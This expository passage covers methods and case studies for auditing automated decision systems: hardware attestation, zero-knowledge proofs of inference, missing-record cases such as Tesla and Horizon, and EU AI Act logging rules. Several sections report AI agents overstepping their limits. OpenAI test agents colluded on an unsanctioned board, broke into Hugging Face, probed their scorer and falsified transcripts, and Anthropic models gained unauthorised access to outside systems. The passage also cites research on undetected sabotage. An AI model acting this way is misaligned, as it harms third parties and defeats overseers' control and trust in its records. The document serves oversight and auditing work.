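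*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's technology, warns that an attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". If the approved program fetched its scores from an outside server, the hash would still match, so someone has to read the code before approving the hash.

### When the operator owns the machine

According to the AMD guide, users have to trust AMD's manufacturing, its firmware, its protection of the root keys, and the party that physically hosts the machine. In 2025, researchers with physical access to leading protected hardware broke its security guarantees.

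This matters more for audits than for ordinary cloud computing. A hospital that rents a server mainly wants to keep its data from the hosting company's software and staff, and it can often rely on guards and locked doors to prevent physical tampering. An auditor worries about tampering by the lender, which has the strongest reason to cheat and, if it owns the server, unlimited physical access to it. An attestation from a compromised machine could identify a model that isn't running.

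Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and said it planned no mitigations. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. SecurityWeek reported that the research also affected attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

The manufacturers' response makes sense for customers who trust their data centre, but it doesn't help auditors when the operator owns the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation hosting a machine also vouch for it, and notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. An auditor could therefore insist on a host that the lender doesn't own, although the host and the lender might still collude.

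### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust whoever has the machine. For application A-7731, the lender proves that it knows weights W and a random number ρ such that

Commit(W; ρ) = C and F(W, x) = y

Here C is the published commitment, x is the application, y is the refusal and F is the agreed procedure for turning weights and an application into a decision. The applicant sees C, x and y but never W or ρ.

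The lender's software breaks the computation into small steps and commits to every intermediate result. Suppose the model were a scorecard that gives 3 points for each 1,000 of income and takes away 2 for each 1,000 of debt. With an income of 31,000 and debts of 12,000, the intermediate results are a = 93, b = 24 and c = 69. They are correct if these three quantities are all zero:

e₁ = a − 3 × 31

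e₂ = b − 2 × 12

e₃ = c − (a − b)

The checker can test all three at once. After the lender commits to a, b and c, the checker picks a random number r and tests whether e₁ + r·e₂ + r²·e₃ = 0. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock. If e₁, e₂ or e₃ is not zero, at most two values of r can make the sum zero. With a prime of about two billion, a false result would pass about once in a billion attempts.

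A real proof also has to hide the weights, show that the score was below the cutoff, and cover far more steps. It draws r from a much larger set to reduce the chance of error. Software can derive r from a hash of the lender's commitments, so no auditor has to be present.

### From decision trees to large language models

Early systems proved facts about a small model's training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which keeps a decision tree and its data secret while proving that the tree was trained under fairness constraints. FairProof concerns individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar decisions. In Luck and colleagues' comparison of nine schemes, it is one of only two that keep checking after deployment.

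*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to neural networks for images and recommendations. The developer commits to its training data and proves that training on those data produced the committed weights. Anyone can then propose an audit question, and the developer answers it with another proof. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. An audit of 1,020 images for copyright or demographic disparity cost $108. An audit that retrained a film recommender to see how its behaviour changed cost $8,456. The method reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against manipulated training data.

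*ZK-SR117* (2026) comes closest to the lender's case. It proves the demographic parity gap on real US mortgage applications from 2022. The test split 32,768 applications into 32 batches. Each batch took less than four seconds to prove, and the combined gap was within 0.29 percentage points of the true one. The lender's 2,000 applications would fit into two batches of that size and take less than eight seconds to prove at the same speed.

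Language models require much more work, because the proof has to account for every intermediate number. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an earlier system that took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the model took to produce them. In September 2026, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reported that proving 16 tokens from the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, still took about 104 seconds on ordinary processors.

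Two systems published in November 2026 show that such proofs are no longer computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, although the paper on grant evaluation had described them that way in April. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, a 2024 system whose times appear in Xia, Xu and Wang's survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

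| System | Parameters in the model | Reported speed on one GPU | Time per token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | 0.39 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 111 tokens a second | 0.009 seconds | Yes |

The table gives only a rough comparison because the systems ran on different GPUs and proved somewhat different things. Solberg puts Sable's overhead at 41 to 50 times what running the model takes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

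### What proofs would cost the lender

Suppose the lender used a language model of Sable's size, and each application, with its instructions and answer, came to 4,096 tokens. Solberg estimates that proving one such decision would cost 6.4 cents, so proving all 2,000 decisions in March would cost about $128. One GPU would need about 51 hours to do this. The proofs would fill about 280 gigabytes, and one processor core would need between 10 and 11 hours to check them all. The cost per decision is affordable for loans, though expensive for a free chatbot.

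Sable is risky for a lender with a private model because its proofs reveal some information about the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights, a number the lender would reach in ten months. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are smaller, at about 18.8 megabytes per request. It reaches its top speed when it processes 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together, which takes nearly four minutes. According to Solberg, by default it checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the text. That would suit a model that answers "approve" or "refuse" in a single token. If the model wrote out its reasoning first, the default check would not prove that the reasoning came from the model.

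Both systems avoid the rounding problem by replacing the original model with a version that uses whole-number arithmetic, but this version behaves differently. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose a different most likely token from the original at 13.7 percent of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions in two sets of text. The auditor should therefore test the whole-number version for fairness, and the lender has to use that version for its customers.

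Methods that need less computing check only part of the model's computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to all the intermediate values. The checker then picks one output at random and follows a random path back to the input, checking the arithmetic at each step. This cuts the operator's work from minutes to milliseconds, but it reveals parts of the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies another form of sampling to models with up to 70 billion parameters, but it ran the largest only once.

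Anchuri and colleagues mention detecting fairwashing as a possible use of their method, but their guarantee covers only models that behave substantially differently from the committed one. If a lender had two models that agreed on 95 percent of applicants, it isn't clear that the method could tell them apart.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for audits on request, and sampling or protected hardware for services with heavy traffic. For the lender's small scoring model, re-running decisions in a secure room is probably simplest if the auditor is allowed to use the model. If the vendor refuses, a zero-knowledge proof seems better than attestation, because proofs for a model that small take little compute and the auditor need not worry about who owns the server.

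### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that the committed model gives outcome y for input x, but not that x is true. If the applicant earns 36,000 and the lender's software enters 31,000, the lender can still produce a valid proof of the refusal. The applicant could detect this if the refusal letter listed the inputs, or if a receipt from the day of the application contained a hash of the original form.

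Honest mistakes in the data cause the same problem. *ZK-SR117* found a placeholder code in its mortgage records that the software had treated as an ordinary number, which distorted the fairness figure. The remedy was to publish the data-cleaning rules and commit to them as well.

The lender can also bypass the proofs, as it can bypass a log, by scoring 200 applications with a separate script or letting a loan officer refuse people whom the model had approved. Valid proofs for the other 1,800 decisions would not reveal this. The bypass is easier to notice if every applicant knows that a letter should come with a proof, and if each proof covers the outcome in the letter as well as the model's recommendation.

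Finally, the committed model may be unfair. The lender could commit to the model that approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, use it for every customer, and correctly prove that it made each decision. The proofs would show that the lender used the same model for everyone, but the auditor would still have to measure the gap in approval rates.

A model can pass an audit on data that its developer knew in advance and then behave differently on new data. Luck and colleagues found that this makes six of the nine schemes they examined, including Confidential-PROFITT, at least partly vulnerable. They propose testing the model on data that are independent of both the model and its training.

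In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test cases. The developer then proves the model's result on those cases without revealing the model's weights. This result can be a difference between two groups. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but that figure does not cover the complete protocol. The auditor needs new cases for the next audit because the developer has seen the old ones.

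## Missing and withheld records in real investigations

A lender that commits to its model in advance makes a later check possible. Most investigators start after something has gone wrong, without any such commitment, and have to rely on whatever records survive. In several cases, courts and researchers have publicly described what they received, what was missing and how they noticed.

### Why a record may be missing

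| Reason | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Never captured | The software made no entry | The program's code and settings at the time |
| Lost | A fault or an accident destroyed the entry | Fault reports from the time, and damage to unrelated entries |
| Routinely deleted | A standing rule removed the entry | A written rule that is older than the dispute and covers everyone's records |
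| Withheld | The entry exists, but the operator hasn't released it | A copy, an index entry or a receipt |

An operator conceals a record if it deletes or withholds the record to keep someone from learning what it contains. Evidence of this motive might be an instruction to staff, a false statement, or a departure from the operator's own rules. Withholding is not always concealment, because a company can say openly that it has removed a passage to protect a trade secret. Routine deletion can become concealment if the operator knows that a dispute has begun and lets the deletion continue because it benefits from the result.

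An investigator can often show that a record is missing without being able to show why.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, and the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing by the SUV. The case that followed in a federal court in Miami, *Benavides v. Tesla*, depended partly on what Autopilot had registered before the impact.

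According to evidence at the trial, the car bundled video and sensor data into a file within about three minutes of the crash and sent it to Tesla's servers. It then deleted its own copy. Police and later the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data, but for years the company said it did not have the file.

The plaintiffs had access to the car's Autopilot computer, and their experts copied its storage chip. They recovered part of the deleted data and found a log showing that the car had sent the file and that Tesla's server had acknowledged it. Tesla then located its own copy.

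Tesla's lawyer told the court that the company had handled the data clumsily but had not tried to hide them. The lawyer said Tesla had believed it didn't have the file, and was glad to find it because the data helped its defence. The company blamed the driver, who had kept a foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had known about the file and kept it from them.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings to drivers, so it doesn't settle why the file was missing for so long.

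The car's deletion of its own copy looks routine, since software often frees storage once an upload succeeds. Tesla eventually found the copy on the server, so the dispute is about whether the company failed to search properly or chose not to produce the file. The upload log doesn't show which, but it did show that the file had existed and where it had gone. The plaintiffs could find the log because it was on a chip in a car that Tesla had sold. If a lender scored applications only on its own servers, applicants would have no similar chip to examine.

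### Remote access to Horizon accounts

The British Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Horizon was an accounting system that did not use AI, and the computer company Fujitsu supplied and supported it. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. The Post Office also prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters and their staff for theft, fraud or false accounting.

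The Post Office's case against a subpostmaster was much stronger if nobody else could have changed the branch's figures. In 2015 the Post Office said publicly that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit or remove transactions already recorded in a branch's accounts. That same year Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu support engineer, said publicly that Fujitsu staff could access branch systems and change data.

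A group of 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court examined Fujitsu's internal fault reports and heard evidence from Roll and the company's staff. It found that Fujitsu could insert transactions into branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, some of these could look as if the subpostmaster had entered them. The court also found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

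Nobody could establish how often staff had used this power. For several years, the logs of users with special access recorded when they signed on and off but not what they changed. Because the software never recorded those changes, no later court order could produce the evidence, and tamper-evident storage would not have helped.

Other records existed, but the people who needed them did not have them. Fujitsu, the Post Office's supplier, kept a log of known errors, in which support staff described faults and how to deal with them. During the case, the Post Office said that earlier versions of the log's entries no longer existed. After the hearings ended in 2019, it disclosed thousands of these versions, explaining that Fujitsu had kept them and that its earlier statement had been a mistake.

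Fujitsu also had a detailed archive of branch transactions, which the Post Office could request. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failures of investigation and disclosure, including failures to obtain this data. A defendant could therefore face trial over a shortfall even though nobody had examined the best record of how it arose.

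The strongest sign of concealment was a reported instruction to shred minutes of calls about Horizon. The Post Office began holding these regular calls in 2013 so that staff could share information about problems with the system. In August of that year Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the Post Office, wrote that he had heard about the instruction. He warned that destroying the minutes could amount to perverting the course of justice. Such an instruction, if someone gave it, would be quite different from a retention rule that happens to remove old minutes.

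The Post Office later accepted that its public statements about remote access had been wrong, and said it had relied on what Fujitsu told it. In January 2024, Fujitsu's European head, Paul Patterson, apologised at the public inquiry and said the company had known about bugs from an early stage and had told the Post Office about them. The inquiry concluded in the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, that some Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that the older system could produce errors. The Post Office had nevertheless maintained that its data were always accurate.

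An auditor of the invented lender could find knowledge split in the same way between the lender and its vendor. The lender might honestly say that nobody can alter a score after the model produces it, while the vendor's support staff do so every week. The auditor should ask both companies whether scores can be altered and request from each a list of the accounts that can alter them.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

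In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, according to the company's own account, reported by Fortune (2026).

OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate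 its key findings.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the program that scored their exercises worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as set, which the makers of ExploitGym had not intended.

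OpenAI supplied all the records behind these findings.

| Record | What the investigators received | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | A copy of the main message board, made on 20 July | Messages sent elsewhere, probably a small minority |
| Transcripts of agents' work | About 1,300, with the agents' full written reasoning | Small parts of most transcripts, and the times of individual actions |
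| Staff knowledge | Conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication |
| Events after 13 July | No transcripts | The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |

OpenAI openly left out the last of these by limiting the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It also excluded earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. Fortune gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which matches the dates of nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed.

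At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection suited a study of how the attack happened but could leave out agents that had used the message board without attacking anyone. After they pointed out in their second private report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

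Wijk and colleagues then checked the transcripts for gaps. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, that estimate could easily be off by five percentage points in either direction.

An auditor of the lender could run much the same test on refusal letters and log entries. The test finds accidental gaps well, and here it gave a usable figure for them. It is weaker against deliberate omission, because one company held both records and could have removed the same agents from each. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of this, and nothing to contradict OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted.

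Wijk and colleagues had more doubt about what the agents might have done to the records. Agents had falsified entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. All the known cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out others that were harder to notice. The copy of the message board was also open to doubt, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out. Auditors usually ask whether an operator could have changed a log, but here they also had to ask whether the system under investigation had changed it without the operator's knowledge.

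OpenAI had the right to redact any information that was not already public. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, so the authors paraphrased some of the rest. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can't check this, but it is more credible coming from outsiders than it would be from OpenAI.

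The invitation also put some pressure on the investigators. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Their openness is unusual, and it is useful because any auditor who depends on an operator's goodwill for the next visit has a similar reason to be gentle.

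### Evidence that only the reviewers saw

In August 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risks from its models, with a fuller internal version and a shorter public one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, assessed the report's argument that misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers describe their work as fairly lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they did not examine the underlying records.

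Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Readers of the public report could not have reached that conclusion without the withheld examples. Those examples made the assessment worse, so the public version gave too favourable an impression. This doesn't show that Anthropic withheld them for that reason. Examples of monitoring failures may well contain information that would help an attacker, so an honest company could have left out the same ones.

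Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's pre-publication checks. The public therefore learned that the withheld examples mattered, even though it did not see them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a second review conducted under similar terms, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

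METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent omission because readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they still cannot check the reasoning. That matters because another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

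For an audit of the lender, the equivalent would be a public report that says, "We relied on an internal test of the model, which the lender does not allow us to describe." Without that sentence, a regulator would not know there was a test to ask for.

### An operator searches its own records

Anthropic has also found incidents by searching its own transcripts. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

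The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search covered the tests in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had access. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling records to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic published that incident on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

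The company had the January transcripts throughout but did not know they were relevant. It had chosen what to search based on which tests it believed had internet access, and the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which tests had it. The outside request helped because it made staff review the records again for a different purpose.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

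Finding all four is only modest evidence that the search is thorough. A search with a 50 percent chance of finding each incident would find all four about 6 percent of the time. The known incidents were also similar, since they all happened in tests built by the same partner, so a search that finds them might do worse on unfamiliar ones. A stronger test would be to plant several kinds of invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

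A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a group of less serious events in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around limits on its access to data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the US. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world effects.

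Anthropic does not name the affected organisations in its report. It says that they asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. For the same reasons, it gives less detail about each case than it otherwise would. Both reasons are sensible, but an outsider who wants to check the claim of minimal impact has to find the organisations first.

These disclosures count in Anthropic's favour, since a company determined to hide the events could have kept quiet about most of them. But Anthropic designed the search, ran it on its own records and judged the results by its own standard of severity. Meta's clean-up of its Ad Library showed that a search that finds no problems can prove little when the operator controls what there is to find.

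### Whether full records would be enough

Even if OpenAI had given the investigators every transcript, without gaps or redactions, they would still have had to read them. Many ran to several million tokens. If each of the 1,300 had contained only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 working years for the whole set.

Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The investigators eventually caught those errors and expect that others remain. The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them,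 but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie. They add that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

More time per transcript may not solve the problem. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which human auditors had full transcripts of research projects. Their audits showed more suspicion of a sabotaged project than of an honest one only about 59 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.588, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation), which was not significantly better than chance.

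A loan log is far easier to read than a research transcript. An auditor with complete and truthful entries for all 2,000 of the lender's March applications could compute the approval rates in seconds. Full records help most when the question is narrow and the answer is in a few fields. They help much less with questions about intent, such as whether Tesla's staff knew they had the file or whether a researcher deliberately chose a weak experiment.

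Someone also has to read the records in time. Fujitsu's archive could have helped subpostmasters at their trials, and OpenAI's systems were recording the agents' work during the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor can ask an operator who reads its logs, how soon after an event, and what that person last found in them. These answers are easier to check than whether the logs are complete, because someone who actually reads them will have left questions, complaints and corrections in other people's inboxes.

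## What the law makes operators record and disclose

An operator can refuse to say who reads its logs unless a law or contract requires it to answer. The broadest such law for AI systems is the EU's AI Act. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the invented lender were in the EU, the vendor that develops and sells the model would be the "provider", and the lender, which uses it, would be the "deployer".

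The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A model in service before the relevant date is largely exempt until someone significantly changes its design. A lender could therefore install a model in November 2027 and avoid the logging rules for as long as it made no significant design changes.

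### What a high-risk system has to log

Article 12 governs system design, so it falls mainly on the vendor. The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, or letting deployers monitor its operation. Article 12 doesn't list the fields a lending model must log.

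It does list them for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist. The log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each period of use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Suppose a camera compares 50,000 faces with a watchlist and reports 20 matches. The minimum log would let an auditor check those 20 and see who confirmed them. It need not include the other 49,980 faces, so the auditor could not tell how many wanted people the system had missed. This limit is reasonable because storing every passer-by's face would be a greater intrusion than most of the errors it might reveal.

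Article 12 doesn't require tamper evidence for any system. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by unauthorised outsiders, but this doesn't cover a lender that edits its own log.

### Six months of retention

Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the automatic logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the lender, but each must keep only the logs under its control. Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", with a minimum of six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

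People may need such records long after six months have passed. The Horizon claimants went to court years after their disputed shortfalls, and the plaintiffs in the Tesla case were still looking for crash data long after the crash. If the lender refused application A-7731 on 4 March 2028 and no other rule applied, it might lawfully delete the entry in September. An operator that wants to avoid scrutiny can choose the minimum retention period, delete the records when it ends, and truthfully say that it followed its retention policy.

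The six-month rule also leaves a gap if only the hosting company controls the logs, since that company may be neither provider nor deployer. The lender could close this gap with a hosting contract that requires the company to keep the logs and provide access to them, and a regulator could ask to see that contract.

### Who may delete a log under the draft standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the details that Article 12 leaves out. Once the EU publishes a "harmonised" standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Vendors will therefore probably read the standard more closely than the Act.

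The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers how AI systems log events. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to Article 12.

The ISO draft of November 2025, printed in part in iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, says that the organisation "shall" identify its own security requirements for protecting the integrity of its logs. It mentions checking log data for tampering only in a list of things that logging "can include". In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "can" a possibility. A vendor could decide that password protection was enough, and neither passage would require it to use a hash chain or send a copy of its logs to an outsider.

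VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, reports that "governance schemes" determine who can read, write or delete logs. The draft defines these as officially adopted rules for managing and controlling a system. If no regulator has written those rules, the operator may be able to give itself permission to delete logs. Outsiders get access only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and later deletion. These conditions are sensible for handling applicants' debts and incomes, but a reluctant lender could also use them to turn away a small research group.

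The European draft is more helpful to auditors in some respects. iTeh's *prEN 18229-1* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that a system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This helps an auditor establish which model made each decision. The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so a refusal that gets no review could be a loggable event. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the vendor must provide for keeping logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause, which could take much longer than six months. The draft also has separate clauses on log protection, lifecycle coverage and privacy.

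Neither standard was in force as a harmonised standard in autumn 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the ISO text had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out for comment. The *Artificial intelligence* page of DIN, the German standards body, still lists the ISO text as a final draft. In October 2026, European Parliament Research counted only one published harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. iTeh gives planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If the committees keep to this schedule, vendors would have about six months before the rules apply, but the committees missed the Commission's earlier deadlines of April and August 2025.

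The faster schedule may also make weaknesses in the standards harder to correct. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that lets the standards bodies skip the final vote on a draft if the comment round is positive, and leave the comments for the next version. If prEN 18229-1 takes this route, an objection that its log protection is too weak might have to wait for a second edition. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these bodies work.

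### What authorities can demand

The vendor of a credit-scoring model assesses its own compliance before sale. The first outsider to examine the evidence may therefore be a market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally its financial supervisor.

The vendor must give the authority the logs it controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. Article 74 also gives the authority full access to documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows this access through a remote interface. An authority could then investigate why group B has a lower approval rate.

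Source code is harder to obtain. Under *Article 74*, the authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must already have exhausted tests based on the vendor's data and documents, or found them insufficient. This order protects trade secrets and does little harm if the vendor is honest, but it means that the authority must first spend time on material that a dishonest vendor may have prepared.

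Only public authorities can use the powers in Article 74. Refused applicants, journalists and hired auditors can complain to one of these authorities.

Lenders must also report to an authority without being asked. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires anyone who uses a high-risk system to evaluate creditworthiness to first assess its impact on fundamental rights. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is testing a template for this assessment and that deployers will have to notify the authority of the results. The lender writes the assessment itself, but it can't later revise the authority's copy. If the lender stated in 2028 that an officer would review every refusal, an auditor in 2030 could check the lender's practice against that statement.

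### Fines for missing logs and false answers

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) charts the maximum fines under Article 99. A vendor or deployer that breaks its main duties, including those on logs, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. One that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces up to €7.5 million or 1 percent. The higher of the two amounts applies, except for small and medium-sized companies, which face the lower.

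The maximum fine for a misleading answer is half the maximum for the breach it might conceal, or a third if the percentages apply. "Incomplete" is the most useful word in the provision for an auditor. It covers a log with 200 refusals missing even if every remaining entry is true, although the authority still has to discover that they are missing.

The EU has not yet used these fines to enforce the high-risk logging rules, which no company has to follow before December 2027. It has started requesting information under separate rules for general-purpose models. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. In an open letter, civil-society groups and members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on what providers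 declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

### The right to an explanation

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives refused applicants rights. If a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is fully automated, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the EU decided what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed the customer as insufficiently creditworthy. The agency resisted explaining how it had reached that result, citing trade secrets.

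The court held that the customer could demand an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would be enough. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, so a lender could still choose one that suits its interests.

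The court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. This may be the most important part of the ruling for an auditor, because it lets someone other than the operator see the material and help decide what stays hidden.

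The GDPR right covers only "fully automated" decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But the right may not apply if a loan officer really reconsiders every refusal, which gives the lender a legal motive, as well as a marketing one, to claim that a person reviews each case. Article 86 of the AI Act will partly fill this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions, even when a person made the final one.

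### Researchers' access to platforms

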